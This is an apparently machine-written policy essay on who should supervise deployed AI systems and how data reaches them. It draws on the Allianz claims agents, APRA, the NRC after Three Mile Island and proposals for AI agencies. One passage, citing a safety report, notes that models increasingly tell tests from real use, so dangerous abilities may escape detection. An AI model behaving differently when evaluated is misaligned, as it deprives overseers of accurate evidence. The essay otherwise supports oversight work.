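# Who should supervise deployed AI systems, and how the supervisor receives data from them

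## What it means to supervise an AI system from outside

Supervising an AI system from outside means monitoring it while people use it and getting it changed when it causes harm. The body that does this, the supervising authority, is part of neither the company that built the system nor the organisation that runs it. Depending on its mandate, it can order changes or only ask for them. Regulators of medicines, banks and nuclear plants have done comparable work for decades, and governments are now deciding how to do it for AI. Much of the difficulty concerns data, because an authority can only act on what it can see, and private companies hold most of the records of running AI systems.

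### The parties around one system

In July 2025 the insurer Allianz began using an AI system called Project Nemo in Australia. Nemo handles claims below 500 Australian dollars for spoiled food, which many households file at once when storms cut the power to their refrigerators. It consists of seven AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out work in several steps. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an imagined customer, Laura in Adelaide, who loses 250 dollars' worth of food in a 20-hour outage. A planner agent starts the work, and a cyber agent handles data security. Other agents check that Laura's policy covers spoiled food, that a matching weather event took place and that the claim shows no signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent then writes a summary for an employee, who decides on the payment. The steps before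 that decision take less than five minutes.

Allianz Australia is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. Allianz seems to be the provider too, since its own teams scoped and delivered Nemo, but agents like these usually run on another company's language model. Allianz does not name the model behind Nemo. In January 2026, Allianz announced that it was developing agents for motor and health insurance claims with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. There is often also a cloud host, which owns the machines. Allianz runs its internal chat platform, which is separate from Nemo, in Microsoft's Azure cloud. As of early 2025, that platform offered models from OpenAI and DeepSeek.

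The affected people are another party, in this case Laura and everyone else whose refrigerator contents spoiled. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) includes people who never use the system but whose lives it changes, such as a job applicant whom a recruiter's software screens out. Each party has a different part of the information about the system.

The authority in this example is the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which oversees how banks, insurers and pension funds manage their risks. It reviewed a selection of large firms in late 2025 and wrote to the whole industry the following April. APRA (2026) found weak monitoring of AI systems after they go live. Firms relied on occasional checks and samples, which APRA considers poorly suited to models that change over time, and few had continuous monitoring that would catch a model going wrong. Where suppliers were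 opaque, firms found it harder to assess the models they were using. APRA threatened enforcement against firms that fail to control these risks. It named no firms, so these findings can't be attributed to Nemo.

Other countries give the job to other bodies. Under EU law, for example, national market surveillance authorities check products, including AI systems, once they are on the market.

### Operators, companies and authorities

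The staff member who approves Laura's payment is also watching an AI system. People often call this "human oversight", but it is a different job from the authority's. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of human oversight with examples from medicine. A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. A system designer notices that a model is getting worse over many cases and retrains it. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining. All of these people can work for the hospital or its suppliers. An outside authority has to judge whether the whole arrangement works, including the parts that no single reviewer can see.

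Suppose Nemo's weather agent kept missing storms in one rural district. A claims handler who opens one file at a time would probably not notice, especially when working from a summary that another agent wrote. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of claims. The handler may also have little real say in the decision. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already made adds only "a veneer of human oversight". An authority could test for this by asking how often handlers overturn the recommendation and how long they spend on each file.

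Companies also monitor their own products, usually faster and in more detail than a regulator could. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, managers have dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes, and possible rejections go to experienced staff. Such checks matter more when no person looks at each case, as with the 49.7% of German pet insurance claims that Allianz processed fully automatically in 2025.

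Self-monitoring is weak because the company chooses what to measure and is harmed by bad news. Manheim and Homewood point out that firms have incentives to hide failures, or at least to avoid looking hard for them. The same worry came up in 2025 at workshops of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on those workshops, which had more than 250 participants, and on 87 papers. One participant asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". The participants did not settle who should do the monitoring instead.

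An outside authority has different incentives from a developer, but it starts out knowing less. Developers know what problems arose in training and how a model did on internal tests, and much of this stays private (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). So an authority cannot replace a company's own monitoring. It needs the company to monitor its systems, and it needs some way to check that monitoring.

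### Why testing before release is not enough

Testing before release is now common, and Rao and colleagues consider it valuable. But supervision is still needed after release, because most AI systems change after they pass their tests and encounter situations the tests did not cover.

Suppliers sometimes update their models faster than customers can check them, and results from tests run before an update may no longer apply. APRA found little sign that firms' contracts dealt specifically with model updates. Deployers also connect systems to new tools. Stein and Dunlop note that performance can change when someone links a model to a web browser or a calculator, or uses it in a new setting. They add that nobody can foresee every interaction between two AI systems. Even with identical input, most current systems can give different answers on different occasions, so a good answer in testing does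 not guarantee a good one later.

The conditions in which a system operates also change after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem of detecting such changes into two statistical tests. One looks for evidence that the incoming data no longer follow the same distribution as before release. The other looks for evidence that the model's performance has fallen. The results can differ. For example, a hospital may begin to see older patients while its model stays just as accurate. The performance test is harder to run because it needs the correct answers, which are often late, expensive or unavailable. An insurer may learn that it wrongly refused a claim only if the customer complains.

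Tests can also give a false picture of the system as it stands. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. In a medical study, models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that commercial pressure gives developers reasons to release quickly.

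Much of this evidence concerns general-purpose models, especially frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. It applies less strongly to a narrow system for small claims, where engineers can list most of what might happen. Some uses may need no supervision, and Manheim and Homewood tentatively give a text adventure game as an example. Open-weight models are harder to supervise because anyone can download their parameters and run them on their own machines. There may be no central operator to watch, and the developer cannot take the model back.

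In practice, supervision after release is still limited. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act relies largely on reporting before a system reaches the market, and companies can generally meet their later duties with periodic reports.

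There is less evidence on whether outside supervision would catch what the tests miss. Stein and Dunlop report mixed evidence from other industries. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow, and accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. For AI, Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well risk management works in practice, partly because there is so little monitoring and incident reporting. Stein and Dunlop also warn that governments that scan people's conversations with AI limit political freedom, so giving the authority more data cannot be the whole answer.

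### Oversight and control

An authority that finds a fault may be able to stop the system, or it may only be able to get the fault corrected later. Manheim and Homewood reviewed how writers on management and engineering use the words for these activities and found much confusion. In their scheme, control acts on the working of the system itself, before or during operation, through measures such as a spending limit in the software or a shutdown procedure. Oversight works through policy and governance, or after the event, as when a regulator reads through last month's refused claims and has the insurer reopen some of them. They use "supervision" for both together, whoever does it.

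Whether a human check counts as oversight or control depends on where one draws the system's boundary. For example, a human inspector who removes faulty products from an automated factory line oversees the machines if the two are treated as separate, but is a built-in control if they are treated as one system. Manheim and Homewood let management choose the boundary but want the choice documented. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly, even for halting a single output. The narrower usage, which separates oversight from control, is more helpful for a supervising authority because permission to read a company's records is a very different power from permission to stop its machines.

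Oversight alone cannot stop harm in progress. An alarm helps only if somebody can act on it, which is why Manheim and Homewood hold that all preventive oversight needs some form of control. The people responding also need enough time. If harm comes faster than they can understand the alarm and react, they can only repair the damage, and some damage is beyond repair. For example, an insurer can pay a wrongly refused 250-dollar claim a month late, but it cannot make a customer's medical file private again after a leak.

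In their account, government oversight tends to fail in these ways, through late detection and irreversible harm, and it depends on outsiders learning about failures early. A good supply of data can shorten the delay in detection, but it can't make the harm reversible.

Where no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates:

coverage × detection × remediation

Coverage is the share of cases that supervision reaches, detection is the share of failures in those cases that it finds, and remediation is the share of detected failures that someone corrects. If these shares were, hypothetically, 90%, 50% and 80%, then 36% of all failures would be corrected (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36). Better data can raise coverage and detection, but remediation depends on what the authority may do and whether the company complies.

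### How data reaches the authority

A log is a time-stamped record of events that a system writes automatically as it runs. Allianz and Anthropic are developing systems that log every decision together with its rationale and data sources. In such a log, Laura's claim might have one line per step, with the time, the agent, the records it read and the result. Telemetry means measurements that a running system automatically sends elsewhere, such as the number of claims per hour and the share that the fraud agent flags. Logs let an investigator reconstruct a single case, while telemetry is better for spotting a sudden change across thousands of cases. Neither is complete by default, and participants in the CAISI workshops described trouble with logging when the parts of a system run on different machines. An incident report is a notice to the authority that a system has caused or nearly caused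 serious harm.

An application programming interface (API) is a defined way for one computer system to request data or actions from another. An authority could use one function of an API to retrieve last week's refusals and another to suspend payments.

A data link is a standing electronic connection that carries data from the supervised system to the authority. The supervised party can send the data (a push link), or the authority can fetch it (a pull link). Rwanda's central bank has used both. The World Bank's *Leveraging 'suptech' for financial inclusion in Rwanda* describes how the central bank pulled data automatically, in some cases daily, from banks with sophisticated computer systems, which spared the banks from assembling reports by hand and reduced errors. Many small savings cooperatives had only just begun to build such systems, so they pushed their figures in Excel templates.

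A one-way link carries operating data to the authority but cannot carry operating commands back. It suits an authority that is mandated to oversee the system but not to control it, and it prevents an intruder at the authority's end from reaching the system through the link. Engineers can build this restriction into the equipment. NIST's glossary defines a *data diode* as any device that lets data travel in only one direction, and describes a *unidirectional gateway* as having hardware that is physically unable to send anything back to the source network.

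That is a problem for pull links, since a request for data is itself a message to the source. The gateway's software avoids this problem by copying databases to the receiving side, where the authority can search the copy as often as it likes. A one-way link will carry false figures as readily as true ones, so the authority also needs authentication, proof that the data came from the stated source and that nobody altered it on the way.

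### The order of the tasks

Whoever sets up outside supervision has to settle the authority's role first, because a body that only watches a system needs different staff and equipment from one that can stop it. The next steps are to choose the body and then give it the legal power to demand data from companies that have reasons to withhold it. After that, it makes sense to choose the data, and then to build and secure the link. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives a good reason to choose the data before building the link, which is that information about failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover later if nobody collected it from the start. Once data arrives, the authority has to act on it and answer to others for what it does.

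Few authorities will start supervising AI without an existing role and powers. APRA already had both over insurers when those insurers began using AI agents, and in April 2026 it was still finalising its plan for supervising the risks.

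## Deciding what the authority may do: watch, advise, direct or take over

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, began to specify a data link before it had decided what to do with the data. It wanted the link because of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, when a reactor lost cooling water, part of its core melted, and NRC staff had to follow events by telephone. According to the NRC's 2022 guidance, *Emergency Response Data System*, spoken reports were too slow and contained too many errors, and wrong figures could distract experts from the real problems for long periods.

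The same guidance lists three questions that the NRC had to answer before designing a better system: what its role in an accident should be, what information that role required, and whether it needed new legal powers. Its engineers started work on the system before the NRC had answered them.

### The dispute after Three Mile Island

By April 1980 the NRC had sent every operating plant a detailed specification for a "nuclear data link", which it hoped to have working by January 1982. A panel of its advisers questioned the staff about the link that April (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Subcommittee on Power and Electrical Systems*, 1980). The panel's chairman, William Kerr, asked for a document explaining what the NRC would do with the data. A staff member replied that his team had started the link as an engineering project, without written directions about its purpose. Kerr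 thought it more rational to first define the NRC's responsibility in an emergency and then ask what data it needed. The staff agreed, but they had a two-year deadline.

People also disagreed about how far the NRC should go. In the NRC's *Report of Special Review Group* (1979), a group of its inspectors asked for a policy on when the agency might take over from the managers of a licensee, the company that holds a plant's licence and runs it. They suggested this might be justified if the licensee was absent, overwhelmed or uncooperative, or was acting imprudently or illegally, but they did not expect inspectors to operate the plant's equipment themselves.

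The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate the accident took a different view. It wanted the licensee to stay responsible for a plant in all circumstances, including during an accident (*Commission Recommendations*). It therefore concluded that licensees must set out in advance what each manager does in a crisis.

Bernard Weiss of the NRC staff took a middle position before Kerr's panel. He said the NRC would never operate a reactor itself, although it might take charge after a transport accident if nobody else had the expertise. But he wanted it to be able to order a licensee to act. J. Carson Mark, a panel member, objected that if the NRC told someone to turn a pump on or off, it would bear total responsibility for everything that happened afterwards. Weiss accepted that the NRC would take on some liability, and pointed out that during the accident an NRC commissioner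 had ordered the licensee not to discharge certain liquids. Mark considered that a policy decision, very different from working the controls. Kerr eventually summed up the licensee's position as being responsible for operating the plant, but not always.

### Four roles

Later in 1980 the NRC reported to Congress on how its operations centre should obtain data from reactors. The report, NUREG-0730, listed four roles the NRC could take: monitoring only, advising, limited direction and assuming management control. Each role adds to the ones before it, since an agency that gives orders must still monitor the plant.

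If an agency only monitors, it checks the licensee's reports and whether the licensee is doing enough to protect the public. The licensee makes every decision about the plant and answers for the results. The NRC eventually adopted a role close to this. Its 2022 guidance lists four kinds of data for that role: the condition of the core and cooling system, conditions inside the containment building, how fast radioactivity is escaping, and the weather, which determines where the radioactivity will go. These data are enough to judge whether people nearby are in danger, but not to run the plant.

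Even a monitoring agency can affect who pays for an accident, because courts may rely on its rules. The Three Mile Island accident led to about two thousand damages claims. A federal appeals court held in 1991 that Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulations, not Pennsylvania law, should set the standard of care in these cases, as *Regulating the Standard of Care Owed to the Public During an Emergency* (1995) recounts.

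An agency that advises gives the licensee its opinion, which the licensee may reject. Liability stays mainly with the licensee. But the NRC inspectors warned that once the agency started helping, it might incur legal or financial obligations and might find it hard to go back to regulating. The agency also needs more data to advise well than to monitor, such as which pumps still work and what the operators have already tried.

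Under limited direction, the agency orders a particular action and the licensee's staff carry it out. If Mark was right, the agency must then answer for that decision. It needs to know the current state of the equipment, what else the order will affect, and whether the staff have followed it.

If the agency assumes management control, it replaces the licensee's managers and makes all their decisions, so it needs all the information they would see. Much of the liability could then pass to the government. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC tried to determine whether it could legally take over a cleanup and whether the government would be liable for damage during one. The NRC's *Task V.E* records that the commission published a study of its legal authority in November 1980 and then asked for no new powers. Its existing power to issue orders and amend licences proved flexible enough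 for the Three Mile Island cleanup.

All of this requires staff. The inspectors thought that perhaps a dozen of their colleagues would go to a plant at first, and that a major accident could require a hundred or more at short notice, not counting anyone to operate the reactor.

### Informal direction

In NUREG-0730, the NRC also worried about "informal direction". An authority that sees more will be tempted to give instructions, even if it has never decided to issue an order. For example, an NRC engineer might see a falling water level on a screen, phone the control room and ask why a pump is off. The shift supervisor, whose employer needs the NRC's approval to stay in business, might then turn it on. If that makes things worse, the supervisor can blame the NRC, which can reply that it only asked a question.

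The NRC's remedy was to give advice only to the licensee's management, and only from one named senior post. Operators would then take instructions only from their own supervisors, and investigators could later establish who had given what advice. Others also wanted one person to be answerable. Time's *Energy* quoted a member of the President's Commission who said that a single director, unlike a committee, "can't pass the buck in an emergency". The commission's proposal to abolish the NRC was not adopted, but under a 1980 reorganisation the NRC's chairman acted for the whole body in emergencies.

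This remedy helps but leaves much of the problem in place. Weiss himself described a range from requests through threats to orders, so a manager may reasonably hear a regulator's advice as the first step towards an order. The rule also does little about questions, or about inspectors already in the control room. The NRC inspectors foresaw that a licensee might ask them for permission to exceed a safety limit when there was no time to consult anyone. The senior post may also pass to someone else during an accident. Headquarters would be in charge for at least the three to six hours a team needed to reach the site, and Weiss called the handover procedure "somewhat" ad hoc.

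The NRC's full advisory committee still had concerns after examining NUREG-0730. Writing for the committee in *Nuclear Data Link*, Plesset (1980) asked for a better definition of how the NRC would use the link and for careful thought about any potential for "clouding the lines of responsibility". The committee also feared that connecting the link to a reactor's instruments could make the reactor less reliable.

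Withholding the data would not have solved the problem either. Jesse Ebersole, another member of Kerr's panel, expected the link to reduce informal direction, because visitors would no longer crowd the control room and make suggestions to the operators. That seems plausible, provided they do not make the same suggestions by telephone. An authority could supplement the NRC's remedy by recording every contact, marking each message as a question, advice or an order, and having the company write down its decision and reasons. A manager would still feel the pressure, but others could see it in the records afterwards.

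These risks might be worth taking if outside advice often prevented disasters. In the NRC's *Task III.A.3*, staff estimated how often it would. They assumed that 90% of accidents leading to a core melt would develop slowly enough for outsiders to help, and that the operators' judgement would fall short in half of them. The licensee's own emergency centre would be available 90% of the time and would then succeed in 75% of cases. For the remaining 25%, the NRC's centre would be available 90% of the time and succeed in half:

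0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.046

So NRC advice by telephone would prevent about 4.5% of core melts. The staff thought that a data link would make the NRC's experts about 50% more successful, which would prevent roughly another 2%. On the same assumptions, the licensee's own emergency centre would prevent about 30% (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75). The staff warned that these figures were very uncertain, and the NRC's share is small partly because the calculation assumes that the licensee's experts try first. Still, judging by these figures, an authority may do more good by making sure a company has competent people on duty than by advising it during an emergency.

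The NRC eventually decided that an elaborate link, which would have interacted with the licensees' systems, did not suit its role. In 1985 it approved a simpler one that used data systems the licensees were already building.

### The four roles for a hospital triage model

Suppose 50 hospitals use the same AI model to rank arriving emergency patients by urgency. Each hospital sees 20 patients a week with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the model ranks 10% of them too low. Then the provider updates the model, and the share rises to 20%.

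At any one hospital, the number of missed cases rises from about two a week to four. Staff could easily overlook this, because even at the old error rate, chance alone would produce four or more misses in about 13% of weeks. An authority with figures from all 50 hospitals would see a rise from about 100 misses a week to 200, which is far too large to be chance. Similarly, the NRC inspectors found that before the Three Mile Island accident, an adviser, some NRC staff and several engineers at the reactor's manufacturer had all noticed to some degree that plants of this make were not responding as expected, but nobody had put their observations together.

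The table shows what the authority would need for each role, in addition to what it needed for the roles above it.

| Role | Response to the missed sepsis | Additional data | Additional staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | Detects the rise and checks whether the hospitals and the provider respond | Weekly rankings, final diagnoses and model version at each hospital | A statistician and a part-time doctor |
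| Advising | Suggests that nurses re-check patients with signs of infection | Full records of the missed cases, and what the update changed | Emergency doctors and machine-learning engineers |
| Limited direction | Orders the provider to restore the earlier version | Whether the earlier version still works with each hospital's software, and proof of the change | A senior official and a lawyer on call |
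| Management control | Runs the triage service in place of its managers | Everything the managers see, including beds, staffing and waiting times | A complete management team, day and night |

When the authority only monitors or advises, each hospital decides whether to keep using the model, and the provider decides whether to repair it. If the authority followed the NRC's rule, it would advise the hospital's medical director, not a triage nurse. If it orders a return to the earlier version, it is responsible for that decision. National law determines whether it would also be liable if the earlier version failed.

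Some orders carry more risk for the authority than others. An order to stop using the model resembles the order not to discharge liquid at Three Mile Island. An order to make the model more sensitive to sepsis is closer to the case of Mark's pump. The model would catch more cases but also move less urgent patients up the queue, so the authority would have to know whether each emergency department could cope. It therefore makes sense to let the authority suspend a model or restore an earlier version, and to leave clinical settings to the hospitals. Management control would add little, because a suspension usually achieves the same result without the authority having to run part of a hospital.

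### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Many AI systems are easier to stop than a nuclear reactor, whose fuel needs cooling long after shutdown. If a hospital's AI system is suspended, nurses can go back to ranking the patients, as long as the hospital has kept enough nurses who know how. An authority should check that enough of them remain before it relies on a power to suspend.

The NRC also had far fewer organisations to supervise. In its estimate for the data link, it counted 50 sites with operating reactors, few enough to station inspectors at them. An AI authority may have to supervise thousands of clinics and small firms, many with no manager who understands the model well enough to weigh advice about it. The authority will often do better to approach the provider, which can correct a fault for all its customers at once. But the provider may not know how each deployer uses the system,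 so the authority can't ignore deployers altogether.

Reactors also keep the same basic design for decades, which gives an adviser time to learn it. AI models change much more often, so the authority would have to state which version its advice or orders apply to and review them after each update.

Speed is the most serious difference. NRC staff told Kerr's panel that their senior managers could assemble in about 20 minutes during working hours and within 45 minutes at other times. That would be fast enough for the triage model, whose errors build up over days, but too slow for a system that blocks bank payments within milliseconds, because no official can advise on or direct a single decision. An authority has to direct such a system beforehand, for example by requiring that it stop itself after blocking a set number of payments in a minute. The authority's staff can then test whether the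 limit works.

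## Choosing the body: the candidates and the arguments for each

Once a government has decided how much authority the supervisor will have, it needs a body that can do the work. It can create a new one, give the job to an existing regulator or intelligence agency, or license private firms. Some people would leave supervision to the developers.

### What the body needs

The body needs legal power to obtain data and, if it gives orders, to enforce them. It needs staff with the technical skill to understand the data. It should be independent of the companies it supervises and of the government of the day, which may want a favoured company left alone or an unpopular one punished. It must be able to keep secrets, since its data may include patients' records and descriptions of weaknesses an attacker could use. Its remit should cover every sector that uses AI, or at least leave no gap between its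 remit and those of neighbouring regulators. The public also has to accept its authority, which is easier when elected politicians set its aims and courts can review its decisions.

Some of these criteria conflict. People with up-to-date skills often come from the companies and may hope to go back. A body that keeps secrets well is hard for the public to check.

### A new agency for AI

In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) proposes a US federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale. The agency would sort algorithms into five types, from fixed instructions to systems that improve themselves. It would leave most of them alone but could require the riskiest to obtain approval before release. Tutt argues that only experts can judge such complex products, that courts are too slow at tracing harm to an opaque algorithm,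 and that an algorithm running a power grid can do grave damage. A single agency could also bring together specialists who would otherwise be spread over fifty states or ten agencies.

One of Tutt's sample standards illustrates why this agency would need data from running systems. A self-driving car would have to show, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on US roads in 2012. If fatal accidents happen at random and at a constant rate, the maker would need about 265 million miles without a single one:

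−ln(0.05) ÷ 1.13 × 100 million ≈ 265 million

No test track could supply that. The agency would have to approve the car on weaker evidence and then watch it on the road.

An agency has strong leverage over companies when it decides which products can be sold. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, points out in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that drug companies have good reason to comply because they can't sell without approval, whereas rich technology firms often treat fines as a routine annual expense. For products already released, the equivalent is the power to withdraw approval.

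The FDA's own record is also a reason for caution. Marks, in *Automating FDA Regulation*, describes critics who find the agency too political and too accommodating to industry. Its faster approval routes accept weaker evidence in return for closer scrutiny after release, but most of the AI health tools registered with the FDA had no plan for that scrutiny. In *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, the AI Now Institute itself warns that approval could become a box-ticking exercise and distract from the enforcement powers that governments already have. Others reject the whole idea, including the R Street Institute, a US think tank, in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*.

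In Brookings' *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, written in 2014, the US law professor Ryan Calo proposed a smaller body, a commission of technical and legal experts that would advise other agencies, lawmakers and courts but make no rules of its own, at least at first. He begins with Toyota drivers who reported that their cars had accelerated unexpectedly. The US road safety regulator lacked the expertise to check the cars' software, so it had to ask the space agency NASA, which cleared the software in 2011. Calo thought that regulators could not keep borrowing NASA's engineers and needed a source of expert advice within government.

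*Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, published in the magazine Reason, doubts, based on bureaucratic precedent, that the commission would turn out as Calo intended. Calo himself gave some support to this doubt when he called the commission the kernel of an agency that could one day regulate. This possibility would matter less if the legislature had to vote on every new power.

In *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) designed an EU body after consulting a stakeholder board, a focus group and ten experts. It would issue guidance, help coordinate national authorities and run a system to alert them to AI risks. They acknowledge that a new regulator may duplicate the work of others, keep expanding its remit, fall under the influence of industry or give false assurance that AI is trustworthy. To avoid duplication, the agency would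 support sector regulators without taking over their tasks. This makes it weak, because its powers would be mainly "soft law", such as recommendations that nobody has to follow. It could fill only the first two of the NRC's four roles, monitoring and advising.

### Existing regulators

A sector regulator such as APRA can start sooner, because it already has legal powers and inspectors and knows what rate of refused claims is normal. Stahl and colleagues cite a 2018 report in which Britain's House of Lords said that existing regulators, with the help of new rules, can deal with many of the problems AI raises.

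Skill and coverage are the weak points. The Toyota case shows a lack of technical skill, while Calo describes a gap in coverage at the US aviation regulator, which at first avoided the privacy problems of drones because its expertise was in safety. Tutt notes that critics accuse agencies of pursuing a narrow mission without regard to side effects, chasing whatever issue is politically prominent, and treating similar risks differently. Tutt thinks splitting the work among many agencies would make these problems worse. The same algorithm might face one set of rules in a car and another in a drone.

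General-purpose models are a further difficulty because they belong to no single sector. If an update makes a model less accurate in hospitals, banks and schools, three regulators may each see a small problem in their own sector. A shared pool of specialists, roughly what Calo proposed, would help them understand the problem but would not give any of them authority over the model's provider.

Data protection authorities work across sectors, as long as a system handles personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommended them as national AI supervisors in its *Opinion 44/2023 on the Proposal for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). It argued that they already enforce the law when AI uses personal data, have experience judging risks to people's rights, and are completely independent. Giving them both jobs would also help keep interpretations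 of data protection law and the AI rules consistent. The EDPS had an interest in the outcome, since in the same opinion it asked for a vote on the board of the planned EU AI office and offered to run the office's secretariat. But independence from ministers is an advantage, especially when the government itself uses the AI system.

However, much of the harm AI can do has little to do with personal data. A model that balances a power grid may use none, and an expert in privacy law cannot tell whether a triage model ranks sepsis patients too low. The EDPS replied that data protection authorities would have to work closely with the regulators of each field, and gave emergency triage as an example. So even under this proposal, one body would not be enough.

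### Security and intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies are used to keeping secrets, and they employ people who understand cyberattacks. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that put the US National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of assessing the cyber abilities of frontier models. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

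Because of the secrecy, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and the public cannot comment on the criteria, as it usually can on federal standards. Ropes & Gray adds that sending a model to an American intelligence agency may raise security concerns in a foreign developer's home country. An agency that spies on foreign computers may also prefer to keep quiet about a flaw it could exploit.

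These drawbacks are easier to accept for a narrow task. Tests of how well a model can attack computers may have to stay secret, because publishing them could help attackers. But checking whether a bank refuses loans unfairly doesn't require secret criteria, and an intelligence agency would be a poor choice for that job.

### Private overseers and developers

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark doubt that governments can develop the technology for supervising AI as fast as companies develop AI. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government decides what results it wants, and the private regulator works out how to achieve them. A company can choose its regulator and later switch.

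In banking, for example, the government might set a minimum level for consumers' access to credit. A private regulator would make rules for its client banks, monitor them and perhaps collect fines. The government could audit random samples of the banks' transactions to see, for instance, how much money laundering had got through. If the results were bad, it could suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

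One danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, because one that failed to deliver the required results would risk its licence. But measuring those results takes some of the expertise that governments find hard to recruit, and Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would have to build it. They also want enough competing regulators to make the threat of losing a licence realistic, since a government will hesitate to close an industry's only regulator.

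Rare disasters are harder to handle this way. Hadfield and Clark give the example of testing whether frontier models could help someone make a biological weapon. Good and bad regulators alike might have no attacks to report for years, so counting attacks would do little to distinguish them. Hadfield and Clark would instead have a group of experts judge each regulator's methods, which brings the scheme closer to ordinary government supervision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on their idea, in the hope that competing private bodies will discover new ways to use AI in supervision.

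Developers have the best data and many of the most skilled people. In 2019, Google maintained that self-regulation and co-regulation had been largely successful. But a developer cannot be an outside authority over its own systems, and it has the incentives Manheim and Homewood described to hide failures. Hadfield and Clark also question the legitimacy of leaving supervision to developers, because how to weigh safety, fairness and other aims against each other is a political question that developers currently answer in private.

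Industry standards do not remove this objection, because most of the experts who write them work for the companies that will use them. The public also has to pay to read many of these standards. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization.

### Evidence on capture by industry

All the outside candidates depend to some extent on the companies for information. This dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists conditions that make capture more likely, and AI meets all of them: technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Policymakers who realise how little they know seek advice from experts, who often work for the dominant companies.

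The measured evidence is more mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US regulations and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups, which counts against the theory that companies gain control by swamping officials with technical material. Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of equal length. Businesses were also not reliably more likely than others to cite their own work. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators.

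This is only modest reassurance, because the study measured citations, not influence. Tran and colleagues mention earlier research finding that businesses had a disproportionate effect on final US rules. Trade associations, which typically represent industry, cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to the associations. Industry also has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

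Supervision probably offers more opportunities for capture than rule-making. Anyone can read the public comments on a proposed rule, but a supervisor deals with the same few companies repeatedly, mostly in private, and may need their engineers to explain the data. A data link can reduce this dependence somewhat, provided the supervisor decides what the link carries and has staff who can interpret it.

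### One central body or several

Tutt's case for one central agency borrows from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren's argument about US consumer credit. Bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but lacked the motivation, while the Federal Trade Commission had the motivation but lacked the authority, so neither did much. Tutt expects the same for AI if many agencies each have authority over a small part of it.

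The main argument against a single agency is that if it makes a mistake or falls under industry's influence, nobody else can step in. Tutt accepts that two agencies are harder for industry to capture than one. Bar-Gill and Warren are less sure that spreading authority helps, because consumer groups struggle to oppose well-funded banks in many places at once.

The risk of industry capture depends heavily on whether a company has to satisfy every authority or only one. Suppose there are three authorities and an industry has a 20% chance of capturing each, independently of the others. If any authority can stop a harmful system on its own, the industry has to capture all three, which has a 0.8% chance (0.2³). If each company can choose its supervisor, capturing one is enough, and the chance rises to about 49% (1 − 0.8³). Real chances are not independent, since the same lobbyists may visit all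 three. But the gap is large enough to be a good reason not to let companies choose, and it explains why Hadfield and Clark's scheme needs a government that will actually revoke licences. However, if all three authorities have a veto, any of them could stop a useful system by mistake.

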